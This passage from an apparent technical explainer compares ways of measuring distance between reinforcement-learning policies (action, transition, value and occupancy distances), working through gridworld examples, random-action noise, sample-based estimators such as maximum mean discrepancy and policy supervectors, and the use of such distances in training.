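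Weighting all cells equally causes both errors, and weighting each cell by how often an agent visits it corrects them. In the sealed room, the action and transition distances both become zero. At the door, the policy that goes through spends 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059 of its discounted time in the decisive cell, so with total variation as D the action distance is 0.059. The bound on the occupancy distance is γ/(1 − γ) = 9 times this, or 0.53. The bound is exact here because the agent never comes back through the door.

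Zhang and colleagues also suggest concentrating the weights on key states, but they point out that we can't identify those states from the action probabilities alone. We have to run the policies or know the transition probabilities to find out where the agents go, so an action distance with good weights depends on more than the action probabilities.

### The action that earns the reward

In Key Action, the agent is rewarded only for choosing "right" in one marked cell, not for reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimate of the occupancy distance does not reveal the difference between the two policies in this grid.

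This can happen, for example, when the marked cell is diagonally below the goal and both policies take the agent to the marked cell in six moves. One policy then goes right and up, and the other goes up and right. The agents are in different cells for only one time step before both reach the goal, so the occupancy distance is only 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.048. But the first policy's return from the start is 0.53, and the second's is 0.

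The occupancy distance is about a tenth of what it was for the two routes along the edges, even though those routes had equal returns and here one policy earns all the return. Policies that differ in position only briefly can differ greatly in return. The value distance is 0.47 because 16 cells lie on a route through the marked cell and have nonzero value only under the first policy.

The reward in Key Action depends on the action, but the order of fineness still holds in the layout above. Only "right" leads from the marked cell to its right-hand neighbour, so the current and next cells together determine the reward.

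The order fails if we move the marked cell to the lower right corner, where "right" and "down" both push against the outer wall. Suppose two policies reach it by the same four moves, after which one pushes right forever and the other pushes down forever. From the corner, their values are 10 and 0, but the transition distance and the occupancy distance over cells are both zero. The occupancy distance over pairs of cells and actions is γ⁴ = 0.66.

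### Replacing actions at random

Both research groups also tested the measures in noisier versions of their grids. At each step, the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability ε, so the agent has full control at ε = 0 and none at ε = 1.

The action distance is the same at every ε, because it compares what the policies choose and the noise comes afterwards. The next-state distribution does change. Let U(s′|s) be the distribution of the next cell after a random action. Then

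P^π with noise = (1 − ε) · P^π + ε · U

The term ε · U is the same for both policies, so it cancels when we subtract one distribution from the other, leaving the original difference multiplied by 1 − ε. The exact transition distance therefore falls linearly to zero as ε rises to 1.

The value distance has no such simple rule, but it can fall much faster. An eight-move route escapes replacement with probability (1 − ε)⁸. If a single replaced action ended the episode without a reward, the return from that route would shrink by this factor:

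| Probability ε of a random action | Action distance, share remaining | Transition distance, share remaining | Chance that eight moves escape replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary grid, a random action may happen to be the intended one, which raises the chance of completing the route without a deviation at ε = 0.2 from 0.17 to 0.27. An agent pushed off its route can also walk back and arrive late. The last column therefore describes an unforgiving task, and most returns will fall more slowly.

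At the door, noise reduces the gap between the two policies because it delays the agent that tries to go through, on average, and sometimes pushes the agent that tries to turn left through by accident. At ε = 0.2, this accident has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 on each visit to the cell in front of the door. With no discounting and unlimited time, the policies' probabilities of reaching the goal differ by 1 without noise and by 0 at any ε above zero, because the agent eventually gets through under either policy.

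In Key Action, the effect of noise depends on whether the reward is for the chosen action or the executed one. At ε = 1, the two policies have equal returns if the reward is for the executed action. If it is for the chosen action, the agents wander in the same way, but one earns a reward whenever it passes through the marked cell and the other never does. The value distance then stays above zero even though neither agent controls its movements.

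### Is it a fault if the distance shrinks?

The researchers interpret the same test differently. Kanervisto and colleagues consider the constant action distance an error, because it is large even when both agents are moving at random. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues criticise the value distance for "poor robustness" because it falls quickly, and praise the transition distance for separating the policies at every level of noise.

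In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues write that the transition and value distances both degrade gradually as noise increases, which agrees with the formula above. But they still write in the figure caption that the transition distance can distinguish the policies in all settings. The figure's horizontal axis runs to 100 per cent random actions, where the exact transition distance is zero, so any remaining difference could only come from sampling error.

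Kanervisto and colleagues are right if we want to describe what the agents do in their present environment. At ε = 1, an observer cannot tell the two agents apart, so a distance that describes their behaviour should be zero. Similarly, when we use a value distance to compare returns in the noisy environment and those returns have become nearly equal, a small distance is accurate, and it would be a mistake to call it fragile.

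If we want to know which of two policies is controlling the agent, a shrinking distance is a disadvantage. But the preprint's argument then supports the action distance, which doesn't shrink, more strongly than the transition distance. The same applies if the noise is temporary. If we compare two policies in a simulator with ε = 0.5 and then use them on a machine that carries out every action correctly, the value distance in the simulator may greatly understate how much their returns will differ on the machine.

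The action distance stays constant only if the noise is outside the policy. If the random replacements were part of the policy, as in some exploration methods, its action probabilities would include them, and the action distance would shrink by a factor of 1 − ε, as the transition distance does. An observer who records only the executed movements will also measure this smaller distance, because the record doesn't show which actions the policy chose.

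Noise shrinks the exact transition distance between every pair of policies by the same factor, 1 − ε, so for any ε below 1, the pair that was furthest apart without noise is still furthest apart. We could divide by 1 − ε to recover the original distances. However, the smaller differences are harder to detect in a limited sample, and Kanervisto and colleagues note that comparisons based on visited states need more data when the environment is very random.

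Noise can change which pair of policies is further apart under the value distance. Suppose two policies differ in value by 1 because only one of them follows an eight-move route to a large reward, and two others differ by 0.5 because only one follows a two-move route to a smaller reward. If any replaced action ends the episode, then at ε = 0.2 the first difference falls to 0.17 and the second to 0.32. This change is useful to someone choosing a policy for the noisy environment.

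### Routes that lie near each other

The occupancy distance was sensible for the door and the sealed room, but another weakness is that it ignores how far apart two routes are on the grid. Any two eight-move routes that share only the start and the goal have an occupancy distance of 0.47, whether they run side by side or along opposite edges of the grid.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with five routes across a five-by-five grid, from the top left to the bottom right. Every route moves only right and down, so all five are equally short. Two stay near the diagonal and a third follows the boundary. Most people would say the two diagonal routes are more like each other than like the boundary route.

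Comparing actions can reverse this order. Fu and colleagues count how often two policies choose different actions in the cells that either one visits. The agent moves from eight cells on each route, so a pair of routes has 16 visits. The two diagonal policies disagree in 8 of them, which gives a distance of 1/2. The diagonal policy and the boundary policy disagree only in the starting cell, which counts twice because both routes visit it, so their distance is 2/16 = 1/8.

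This result depends partly on actions that the agents never take. When we evaluate the boundary policy in a cell on the diagonal, we ask what it would do in a place its route never reaches. Fu and colleagues were free to choose these actions, and in their example the two policies agree there. If the boundary policy made the opposite choices in the middle of the grid, its route would be the same, but its action distance from the diagonal policy would be much greater. The example therefore proves that an action distance can give the wrong order, but not that it always will.

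Measures based on the distance between cells give the expected order:

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | A diagonal route and the boundary route |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with different actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Difference between the lists of visited coordinates | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance over visited cells | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The second measure compares where the agents are after the same number of moves, whereas the earth mover's distance ignores timing. Fu and colleagues leave out the start and the goal and give each of the seven remaining cells a weight of 1, so 5.7 and 11.3 are total distances. The averages per cell are about 0.8 and 1.6 cell widths.

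The last two of the five routes show the problem with plain occupancy. Neither shares any cells with the boundary route except the start and the goal. One stays mostly near the same upper boundary, while the other lies further away. Total variation puts both at the same distance from the boundary route because it ignores how close cells are to each other. The earth mover's distance takes this closeness into account.

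### How far apart are two states?

To use the earth mover's distance, somebody has to decide how far apart any two states are. The distance between coordinates is an obvious choice in an open grid, but it is less convincing in the grid with the barrier. The bottom cells on either side of the barrier are one cell width apart, yet the agent needs nine moves to get from one to the other because it has to go up to the door and down again. With coordinates, two agents stuck on opposite sides of the barrier would appear close together.

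We could count moves instead, but this requires knowing the transitions, and the count isn't always a metric. In leave-or-stay, for example, the number of moves between the two states is 1 in one direction and infinite in the other. Fu and colleagues assume that the state is already described by meaningful features, such as the positions of objects. They acknowledge that an agent that receives only images must first learn a suitable representation, and that the results can depend on how good this representation is.

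In the football match with the idle player, the choice of features determines whether random actions count. If the player's actions have no effect, they don't affect a distance between states. If the player wanders around at the back, the state changes, and the distance reflects this unless the player's position has little weight.

Fu and colleagues tested adding actions to the state description. Their training method rewards each new policy for visiting states far from those of earlier policies, and they counted the distinct strategies among four policies. With three attackers, the average was 3.0 with or without the actions. With 11 players, adding the actions reduced it from 3.3 to 2.3 in a counterattack and from 2.7 to 1.0 in a corner kick. These averages come from only a few training runs, but we would expect this fall if most players' actions have little effect on the attack.

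A distance that leaves out the actions can still mislead. Fu and colleagues first tried to measure variety in football by how widely the visited states were spread, using the distances between neighbouring states. A set of four policies with four different passing strategies scored 0.0378. Another set, trained without any reward for variety, scored slightly higher, at 0.0397, even though its policies always passed to the same player.

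The players' positions dominated the measure. Shooting from a different place changed the state considerably, while an extra pass between two nearby players barely changed it. Fu and colleagues therefore compared the policies by the order in which the players received the ball. This comparison separated the strategies they were interested in, but it is specific to football, and they had to know which differences mattered before they could define it.

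## Why can no single distance serve every task?

Two tasks can require opposite answers about whether the same two policies are far apart. Even with a better formula, Fu and colleagues would therefore still have had to decide which differences mattered in football.

### What a distance has to do

Suppose we use policy μ in place of policy π, and let L(π, μ) be the resulting loss in a particular task. If we want to predict returns, L is |J(π) − J(μ)|, the error from reporting one policy's return as the other's. If we want to copy a demonstrator's actions, L is the total variation between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over all states.

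A distance d fits the task if d is zero exactly when the loss L is zero, and if a small d guarantees a small L. The second condition holds, for example, when L is never more than some constant times d.

A distance d between two policies produces a false merger if it is zero even though swapping one policy for the other causes a loss L, and a false separation if it is positive even though the swap causes no loss. A bound of the form L ≤ C · d rules out false mergers but permits any number of false separations.

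### One pair of routes, two tasks

No single distance suits both predicting a policy's return and copying its actions. The northern and southern routes through the two-by-two room both have a return of 8.1, so the distance between them must be zero for predicting the return. But one route goes north from SW and the other goes east, so the distance must be positive for copying the actions.

The proof holds however we compute d, whether we change the weights, replace total variation with Wasserstein distance or train a neural network. As long as the result is one number for each pair of policies, that number is wrong for one of the two tasks. Both tasks use the same room and reward, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing different environments.

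The proof assumes that in some tasks the demonstrator's route matters even when another route earns the same return. For example, a demonstrator may avoid SE for a reason that the reward function leaves out, such as a wet floor. Sometimes people copy a demonstrator only to earn the same return. The choice of route then doesn't matter, and the two tasks are the same.

### The less we know, the finer the comparison

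Even predicting the return is a different task under different rewards. If we add a reward of 1 for each time step in NW, the northern route's return rises to 9 while the southern route's stays at 8.1. A distance that merges the two routes therefore suits the old reward but not the new one.

Suppose we want to predict the return from the start under any reward that depends only on the state. One such reward is 1 in a single cell and 0 everywhere else, and the return is then that cell's share of the discounted time, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with equal returns under all these rewards must therefore have equal shares in every cell, so the occupancy distance has the right zeros. Similar reasoning gives a suitable distance for other cases:

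| Return we want to predict | Distance with the right zeros |
|---|---|
| From the start, one known reward | Difference in J |
| From every state, one known reward | Value distance, comparing V |
| From the start, any state reward | Occupancy distance over states |
| From every state, any state reward | Transition distance |
| From the start, any reward | Occupancy distance over state-action pairs |
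| From every state, any reward | Action distance |

The averaged distances must give every state some weight. The last row holds because an agent spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time in its starting state. Its occupancy measure from that state therefore determines its action probabilities there.

The action distance is suited to copying a policy, and it is also zero for the right pairs of policies when we don't yet know where the agent will start or what reward it will receive. As we learn more about the task, we can use a coarser distance, which treats more policies as the same.

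Which differences between reward functions matter also depends on the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function leave the objects computed from it unchanged, and partially orders these invariances. For example, someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

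### Can we get around the proof?

Neither adding nor multiplying the three distances gives one that suits every task. The sum is zero only if every term is zero, so it has the same zeros as the action distance. With total variation and equal weights, the two routes are 1/4 apart in actions, 1/4 in transitions and 0 in values, so the sum is 1/2 even though their returns are equal. No positive coefficients can bring this to zero, and setting the first two coefficients to zero leaves only the value distance. The product is zero for the two routes, so it cannot be used to tell them apart when someone is copying the actions. It is better to report the three distances separately, although this no longer gives a single distance.

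We could also always use the finest distance and accept its false separations. This is reasonable if we only want a guarantee, because false separations make us too cautious but never wrong. However, the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. With state rewards and γ = 0.99, it ensures that two policies' returns differ by at most 1 per cent of the largest possible return only if the average action distance is below about 0.0001.

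False separations also make it harder to learn from examples, especially in a task like Upworld, where most policies share their values with many others. A finer distance is not always better, or we would simply compare the networks' parameters.

The transition distance, which Zhang and colleagues recommend in the preprint as a "generally preferred choice", suits neither of our two tasks. It separates the two routes even though their returns are equal, and it treats staying put and pushing against a wall as the same even though they are different actions.

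The transition distance can also miss a loss of reward when the actions themselves are penalized, as with a penalty for pushing against the wall. In LunarLander, one of the tasks in the preprint's experiments, a simulated spacecraft loses 0.3 points for every frame in which it fires its main engine. Firing also pushes the craft, so the penalty will usually show up in the next state, and the transition distance may work well enough there. We can't know without checking how the actions' penalties relate to their effects.

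The 2026 version instead has a table of "promising" comparisons for different uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing values for ordinary reinforcement learning, transitions or values for modelling opponents and adapting policies, and using all three comparisons for policy search. This is closer to what the proof implies, but their training experiments cover only ordinary reinforcement learning, so the other suggestions are still conjectures.

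### No weights are enough

Adjusting the weights p(s) is a more promising fix. If we know enough about the transitions or the returns to identify a decisive cell, such as the one at the door, we can concentrate the weight there.

In the two-by-two room, even this knowledge isn't enough. Suppose a third policy stays in SW forever and otherwise acts like the northern route. Its return from SW is 0. This policy and the southern route each differ from the northern route only in SW, so if SW has weight w, both are at distance w from the northern route under the action distance based on total variation. Whatever the weights, a policy that loses none of the return is as far from the northern route as one that loses all of it. The transition distance has the same problem, because the three policies lead from SW to three different cells.

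We could choose new weights for each pair of policies, with w = 0 to compare the two routes and w = 1 to compare the northern route with the policy that stays. But to choose them we would first have to compare the returns, which are what we wanted to predict.

Finally, we could learn a distance from data. A network trained to place policies with similar returns close together may work very well for predicting returns, but by the proof it can't also fit the copying task. For that we would need another network, or one network that also takes a description of the task as input. Either way, the two routes now have a different distance for each task, and someone still has to choose what the network should learn, even if the same training method works for every task.

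### When the task is fixed

A given task can have an essentially unique right distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove this in *STARC* for distances between reward functions, where the task is to optimise a learned reward in place of the true one. They measure the loss as the largest possible drop in true return from switching from one policy to another that is at least as good under the learned reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst true returns.

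They construct a family of distances that bound this loss from both sides. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that some such replacement causes a large loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds must agree with theirs up to constant factors, because each distance is within constant factors of the same loss.

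The same reasoning applies to policies. If two distances each bound L from both sides by constant multiples, they also bound each other. So for predicting the return from the start, the difference in J is the only right distance, up to constant factors. But we can't use it as a starting point, because anyone who can compute it already knows the answer, so in practice we have to approximate it from policies whose returns we know.

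The uniqueness holds only for a fixed environment and a fixed definition of loss. Skalse and colleagues use distances that depend on the environment's transition probabilities. They prove that EPIC, an earlier distance designed not to depend on the environment, does not guarantee that a small distance means a small loss under their definition. They add that a weaker definition of loss might allow more permissive distances.

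### What "universally optimal" can mean

Zhang and colleagues conclude in the preprint that no comparison of policies is "universally optimal". This claim is true, false or undecided depending on how we interpret it.

If a universally optimal distance must be zero for the right pairs of policies in every task, the example of the two routes proves without any experiments that none exists.

The proof doesn't apply to a distance that only has to give a valid bound on the loss in return for any reward, because a bound permits false separations. The action distance gives such a universal bound, but it is often too loose to be useful when the horizon is long.

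Serving every task could also mean giving the best measured result in every task. Only experiments can settle whether one distance does this, because a distance that is zero for the wrong pairs may still be easier to estimate from a small sample or easier for a training method to use. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing reward functions on 49,152 pairs and measured how well each correlated with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. One of their distances had a correlation of 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC. Changing its norm (the formula for the size of a difference) raised the correlation to 0.873, although their theory treats the two versions as equivalent. Some measures that didn't treat all equivalent reward functions as the same also appeared to do as well as those that did, provided they used a suitable norm.

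In the preprint's experiments, different distances performed best in different tasks. The more reliable these results are, the more strongly they suggest that no single distance is best for every task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have a theory of fineness but not of optimality, and say that optimality should depend on the problem.

Their table of comparisons also has a column for "task relevance", with entries from "none" to "high". They give a definition and a proof for fineness, but no formula for relevance and no test that could show an entry to be wrong. In rating relevance, they also assume that the task is to earn a return. They rate comparing actions as "low", but for someone copying a demonstrator it is the most relevant comparison.

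### The same choice among states

Researchers who compare states instead of policies have reached a similar position. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman use their 2006 classification of five ways to group states. The finest preserves the rewards and transitions, and the coarsest preserves only the best action.

In an example from Walsh and colleagues, each state has an X coordinate, a Y coordinate, a colour and a counter. Grouping states by the best action and its value lets a planner ignore the colour and the counter and still find an optimal policy. Grouping them by the best action alone lets it ignore Y too, but the resulting policy is suboptimal. Walsh and colleagues note that methods which search directly for a policy may still work with this coarser grouping.

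*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) extends the comparison from groups to distances. One of its distances, the lax bisimulation metric, treats two states as equal if every action in one has a counterpart in the other, possibly a different action, with the same reward and equivalent next states. In the two-by-two room, NW and SE are equal under this metric because going east from NW and going north from SE both reach the goal.

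This is correct for predicting the best value of a state, which is 9 in both cells, but wrong for predicting the value of a particular action. Going east is worth 9 in NW, but in SE it pushes the agent against the wall and is worth 8.1, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

Le Lan and colleagues found the same difference in 100 randomly generated tasks with 200 states and five actions each. They estimated the values of unknown states by copying them from the nearest known state. The lax metric had the lowest error for the best value of a state but generalised poorly for the values of particular actions, where a metric based directly on those values did particularly well. The distances that only marked states as equivalent or not treated most states as different from all others, and they performed poorly in both tests.

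New uses can also require new comparisons. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for ignoring information about states when estimating one policy's return from data that another policy collected.

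## How are the distances measured when only samples are available?

We could calculate the gridworld distances exactly because we had complete tables of action probabilities, transition probabilities and values. For a walking robot, nobody has complete tables of transition probabilities or values, so researchers estimate the distances from recorded runs. Some of these estimates measure something slightly different from the distance they are named after.

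### What each distance costs

The action distance requires the least sampling. If we have both policies and a list of states, we can compute the action probabilities in each state and compare them without further runs. The transition and occupancy distances also depend on the environment, so they require runs or a model of the transitions. The value distance requires whole returns, and each return takes a full episode to collect and is affected by every chance event in that episode.

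In leave-or-stay, we can compute the distance of 0.01 exactly from the action probabilities. If we only watch 100 of policy B's moves from the state that gives reward, there is a 37 per cent chance that B never leaves, in which case we estimate the transition distance as zero. With γ = 0.99, B's return has a standard deviation of 28.7, because B may leave at once or after several hundred steps. We would need about 825 episodes to estimate the mean return with a standard error of 1.

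### The distance between two actions

Even the action distance needs a rule for how far apart two actions are. For RevengeBench, their test of how well language models reconstruct hidden game-playing programs, Rahmani and colleagues wrote a different rule for each of five games:

| Game | What the program chooses | Distance between two choices |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if equal, 1 if not |
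| Halite | A command for each cell it owns | Share of commanded cells where the commands differ |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 between folding and anything else; otherwise the difference in raise size on a logarithmic scale |
| RoboCode | Speed, turns of the body, gun and radar, and firing power | Average difference over the five controls, each divided by its range |
| RobotRumble | Move or attack, and a direction, for each unit | Average over units: 0 if equal, 0.5 if only the direction differs, 1 otherwise |

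A smaller penalty for a neighbouring direction was considered for BattleSnake but rejected, because the same direction can be the best move or a fatal one depending on the board.

For poker, Rahmani and colleagues define the size of a raise of b chips from a stack of S as log(1 + b)/log(1 + S), and they count both checking and calling as a raise of zero. With 1,000 chips, raising 50 instead of 10 gives a distance of 0.22, but raising 550 instead of 500 gives only 0.014. They chose this scale because they consider differences between small raises more important strategically than the same differences between large ones.

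The RoboCode rule weights all five controls equally because there was no principled reason to favour one. A robot that always fires at full power is therefore only 0.2 away from an otherwise identical robot that never fires. Equal weighting is reasonable for judging how much of a program's behaviour a model has reproduced, but probably not for predicting which robot wins.

The rules also produce distances on different scales. When Rahmani and colleagues picked five other programs at random and kept the one closest to the target, that program's average distance from the target was 0.10 in RoboCode and 0.57 in Halite. So a distance of 0.1 is unremarkable in RoboCode but very good in Halite.

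### An estimate from a few points

RevengeBench can run two programs on the same state and compare their actions. Next states are harder to compare, because a recording contains only what followed the action the agent took. Zhang and colleagues estimate their distances with maximum mean discrepancy, which they can compute from samples without first estimating probabilities.

Let x₁, …, x_N be outcomes under one policy and y₁, …, y_M outcomes under the other. The Gaussian kernel k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how similar two outcomes are. It is 1 if they are equal and approaches zero as they move apart. The estimate is

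MMD² = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) + (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ,yⱼ) − (2/NM) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ,yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples.

Suppose two trials of one policy end at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and two trials of another end at 1 and 2. With a width σ of 1, the kernel is 0.607 for points 1 apart and 0.135 for points 2 apart. The average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803 within each sample and (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587 between the two samples. This gives MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432, so the distance is 0.66.

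The distance would be 1.27 whether the second policy had ended at 5 and 6 or at 50 and 51, because the kernel is practically zero in both cases. A kernel width of 10 would separate these two cases but reduce the distance in the original example from 0.66 to 0.10. The width therefore determines which differences the estimate can detect.

Small samples also make policies look too far apart. Suppose a policy ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we draw two samples from it. If one sample is {0, 1} and the other is {1, 1}, the estimated distance is 0.44, although the true distance is zero. This bias arises because the formula includes each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, but with 100 points in each, the estimate is still typically about 0.06.

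### From next states to pairs of states

To estimate the transition distance as defined, we need several next states from the same state under each policy. Zhang and colleagues consider this often impractical. A robot, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same posture and speed. They therefore compare the distributions of whole pairs (s, s′), each a state and the one that followed it:

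Substitute distance = D( P^π(s,s′), P^μ(s,s′) )

The probability of a pair (s, s′) is the share of time the policy spends in s multiplied by the probability of moving from s to s′. The substitute therefore combines which states a policy visits with what it does in them.

In the two-by-two room, the northern route's discounted shares are 0.1 for SW→NW, 0.09 for NW→NE and 0.81 for staying in NE. The southern route has 0.1 for SW→SE, 0.09 for SE→NE and the same 0.81. The total variation between them is 0.19. The transition distance, weighted by either route's visits, is 0.1 because the two policies differ only in SW. The other 0.09 of the total variation arises because one route passes through NW and the other through SE, although the policies would make the same move as each other in each of these cells.

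This mixing can be an advantage. For the two policies that differ at the door, the substitute distance is 0.59, close to the occupancy distance of 0.53, whereas the transition distance weighted by visits is only 0.059.

If both policies start from the same distribution, equal transitions lead to equal shares of every pair, which in turn lead to equal occupancy. The substitute's fineness is therefore between that of the transition distance and that of the occupancy distance from the task's start. It can't detect a disagreement in a state that neither policy visits. When Zhang and colleagues report a "transition distance" estimated this way, it is closer to an occupancy distance than the name suggests.

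They give the substitute as an example of a general approach. If we did the same for actions, we would compare state-action pairs (s, a), which gives the occupancy distance over those pairs. Both estimates would then depend on which states the policies visit, so they should agree more often than the original definitions do.

In tasks with small steps, the location can outweigh the effect of the action almost completely. Suppose one policy moves from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0 to −0.1. With a kernel width of 1, the distance between these two pairs of state and next state is 0.20. If the second policy instead moves from 3 to 3.1, the same movement as the first policy's but in a different place, the distance is 1.41, the maximum. If we can reset a simulator to any state, we can avoid this by sampling both policies' next states from the same starting points.

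### Policy supervectors

Kanervisto and colleagues compare only the states that policies visit and leave out the next state. Their main method, the policy supervector, comes from speaker recognition, where a similar vector represents a person's voice.

They first pool the states visited by all the policies and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as K overlapping clusters. Cluster k has a weight wₖ, a centre mₖ and a covariance matrix Cₖ, which describes its spread. They then move each centre towards the average x̄ₖ of one policy's own states in that cluster:

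mₖ^π = αₖ · x̄ₖ + (1 − αₖ) · mₖ, where αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + 16)

Here nₖ is the number of the policy's states in the cluster, and a state between clusters counts partly towards each. The supervector is the list of all K adapted centres, and the distance between two policies is

½ · Σₖ wₖ · (mₖ^π − mₖ^μ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (mₖ^π − mₖ^μ)

This is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures and, unlike that divergence, it is symmetric.

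Suppose a one-dimensional cluster has weight 0.5 and variance 1, and one policy's states average 1 above the shared centre while the other's average 1 below. With 48 states from each policy, α is 0.75, so the adapted centres are 1.5 apart and the cluster adds 0.56 to the distance. With 16 states from each, it adds only 0.25. The adaptation keeps a few unusual states from moving a centre far, but it also makes the policies look too similar when samples are small. The MMD estimate has the opposite bias.

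A more serious weakness is that the method adapts only the cluster centres. Suppose one policy spends 90 per cent of its time in the left of two rooms and 10 per cent in the right, and another does the reverse. If there is one cluster per room and both policies' states have the same average within each room, no centre moves, so the supervector distance is zero while the occupancy distance is 0.8. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could also adapt the weights and covariances, but they adapt only the centres so that they can use this distance formula.

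### Discriminator networks

Kanervisto and colleagues also adapted a method that does depend on how often policies visit each state. For each policy, they train a neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish that policy's states from the states of all the other policies. The ideal output is

D(s) = p(s)/(p(s) + q(s))

where p is the density of the policy's own states and q that of the others. The density ratio p(s)/q(s) is therefore D(s)/(1 − D(s)), and we can obtain it without estimating either density. For example, an output of 0.8 means that the state is four times as common under this policy as under the others. Such ratios can also serve as a penalty during training.

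The method compares two policies by averaging the inverse ratio q/p from the first policy's network over the second policy's states, repeating this with the policies swapped, and adding the two results. A state where the network outputs 0.1 contributes 9 to its average. Even with the logarithm of the ratio limited to between −10 and 10, a single state can contribute about 22,000, so one such state in a thousand raises the average by about 22.

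The result isn't a pseudometric, because if all the policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the distance between any two of them is 2 instead of 0. Kanervisto and colleagues require only that a distance be symmetric and never negative, and they rescale all distances to run from 0 to 1 before comparing methods.

### Tests of the state-based estimates

Researchers tested these methods in five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on two legs. In each task, they trained three agents and saved 100 versions of each agent's policy during training. They then estimated the distances between the versions from 10, 25, 50 or 100 episodes per policy, and repeated this three times.

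To test whether a method separates different policies, they correlated its distances with the differences in average return. To test how sensitive it is to sampling, they measured how much its distances varied between repetitions and how far those distances were from the ones it gave in a single repetition with 100 episodes.

Distances from the discriminators and from a single Gaussian fitted to each policy's states both correlated with return differences, but they needed many episodes to become stable. Supervectors with 64 clusters were more stable with few episodes, which Kanervisto and colleagues attribute to fitting the mixture to data from all the policies. In some tasks, however, one to four clusters gave the most stable results.

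Dividing each state variable into ten bins and counting visits to each resulting cell also worked well in small tasks. But the walking task has 24 variables, which makes 10²⁴ cells, and the method ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB. A network that encoded whole trajectories, including the order of the states, performed poorly and took four days on the walking task alone.

These tests support supervectors as a practical tool, but they don't show that the distances are correct. A method could be perfectly stable and still wrong, as in the example of the two rooms. Correlation with returns is also an odd test for a method meant to separate policies with equal returns, as Kanervisto and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 100 policies in each comparison also come from one training run, so their returns and behaviour may both change simply because training progresses.

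In a separate experiment, agents learned to imitate an expert in two tasks, and their supervector distance to the expert was measured after each pass through the data. The correlation between this distance and the agent's return averaged −0.465, with a standard deviation of 0.297. Agents closer to the expert tended to earn higher returns, but the relationship was loose.

### The length of a learning path

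With a distance between policies, we can also measure how directly a training method reaches its final policy. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, treat training as a path from an initial policy π₀ to an optimal policy π_N. They measure each step by the Wasserstein distance W between the policies' state-action occupancy measures, and define

Effort of sequential learning = Σₖ W(πₖ, πₖ₊₁) / W(π₀, π_N)

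An effort of 1 means that training took the shortest possible path. If the initial policy is 4 away from the optimal one and three updates cover distances of 3, 5 and 2, the effort is (3 + 5 + 2)/4 = 2.5. If the first update led away from the optimal policy and the other two led towards it, 7/10 of the movement was useful. Nkhumise and colleagues call this fraction the optimal movement ratio.

Because the Wasserstein distance W obeys the triangle inequality, the effort is at least 1. If rewards differ by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the two policies' returns differ by at most L/(1 − γ) times W.

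W is estimated by collecting runs from each policy and calculating the cost of turning one set of state-action pairs into the other. This calculation compares actions through the states in which the agent takes them, so the result depends mainly on the chosen distance between states. In a grid, that distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, because the agent can't move diagonally. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, it is the straight-line distance.

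In a five-by-five grid with frequent rewards, the algorithm PSRL, which plans with randomly sampled models of the task, needed 34 updates on average to reach an optimal policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a method based on neural networks, needed 980. The effort was 23.2 for PSRL and 9.3 for SAC, so SAC made many more updates but followed a much more direct path.

Sampling error is a particular problem for this measure. Nkhumise and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the path's length. The bound grows in proportion to the number of updates, and its main term falls only with the square root of the number of runs per policy. When the environment is random, two sets of runs from an unchanged policy will usually differ, and this difference adds to the path's length.

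When Nkhumise and colleagues made the grid's transitions random, the effort rose from 23.2 to 55.4 for PSRL and from 9.3 to 445 for SAC. They interpret the increase as a sign that the task is harder, but part of SAC's increase could be sampling error accumulated over its roughly 2,463 updates, compared with about 76 for PSRL. Measuring the distance between two sets of runs from the same policy would show how large that part is.

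## Which distance should control policy changes during training?

The effort of sequential learning describes a path that training has already taken, but a training method can also use a policy distance while it runs. It can cap the distance so that each new policy stays near the previous one, or reward distance so that several policies end up solving the task differently. In the published tests, comparing actions has generally worked best for limiting change, and comparing visited states has generally worked best for encouraging variety, though much of the evidence on limiting change comes from one small grid.

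### Keeping the new policy near the old one

An agent learns from runs of its current policy, π. To judge a candidate policy μ without running it, a training method can weight μ's advantages by π's visits, an estimate that becomes less reliable as μ moves away from π. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, therefore maximises the estimated gain within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update:

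maximise Σₛ d^π(s) · Σₐ μ(a|s) · A^π(s,a), subject to distance(π, μ) ≤ δ

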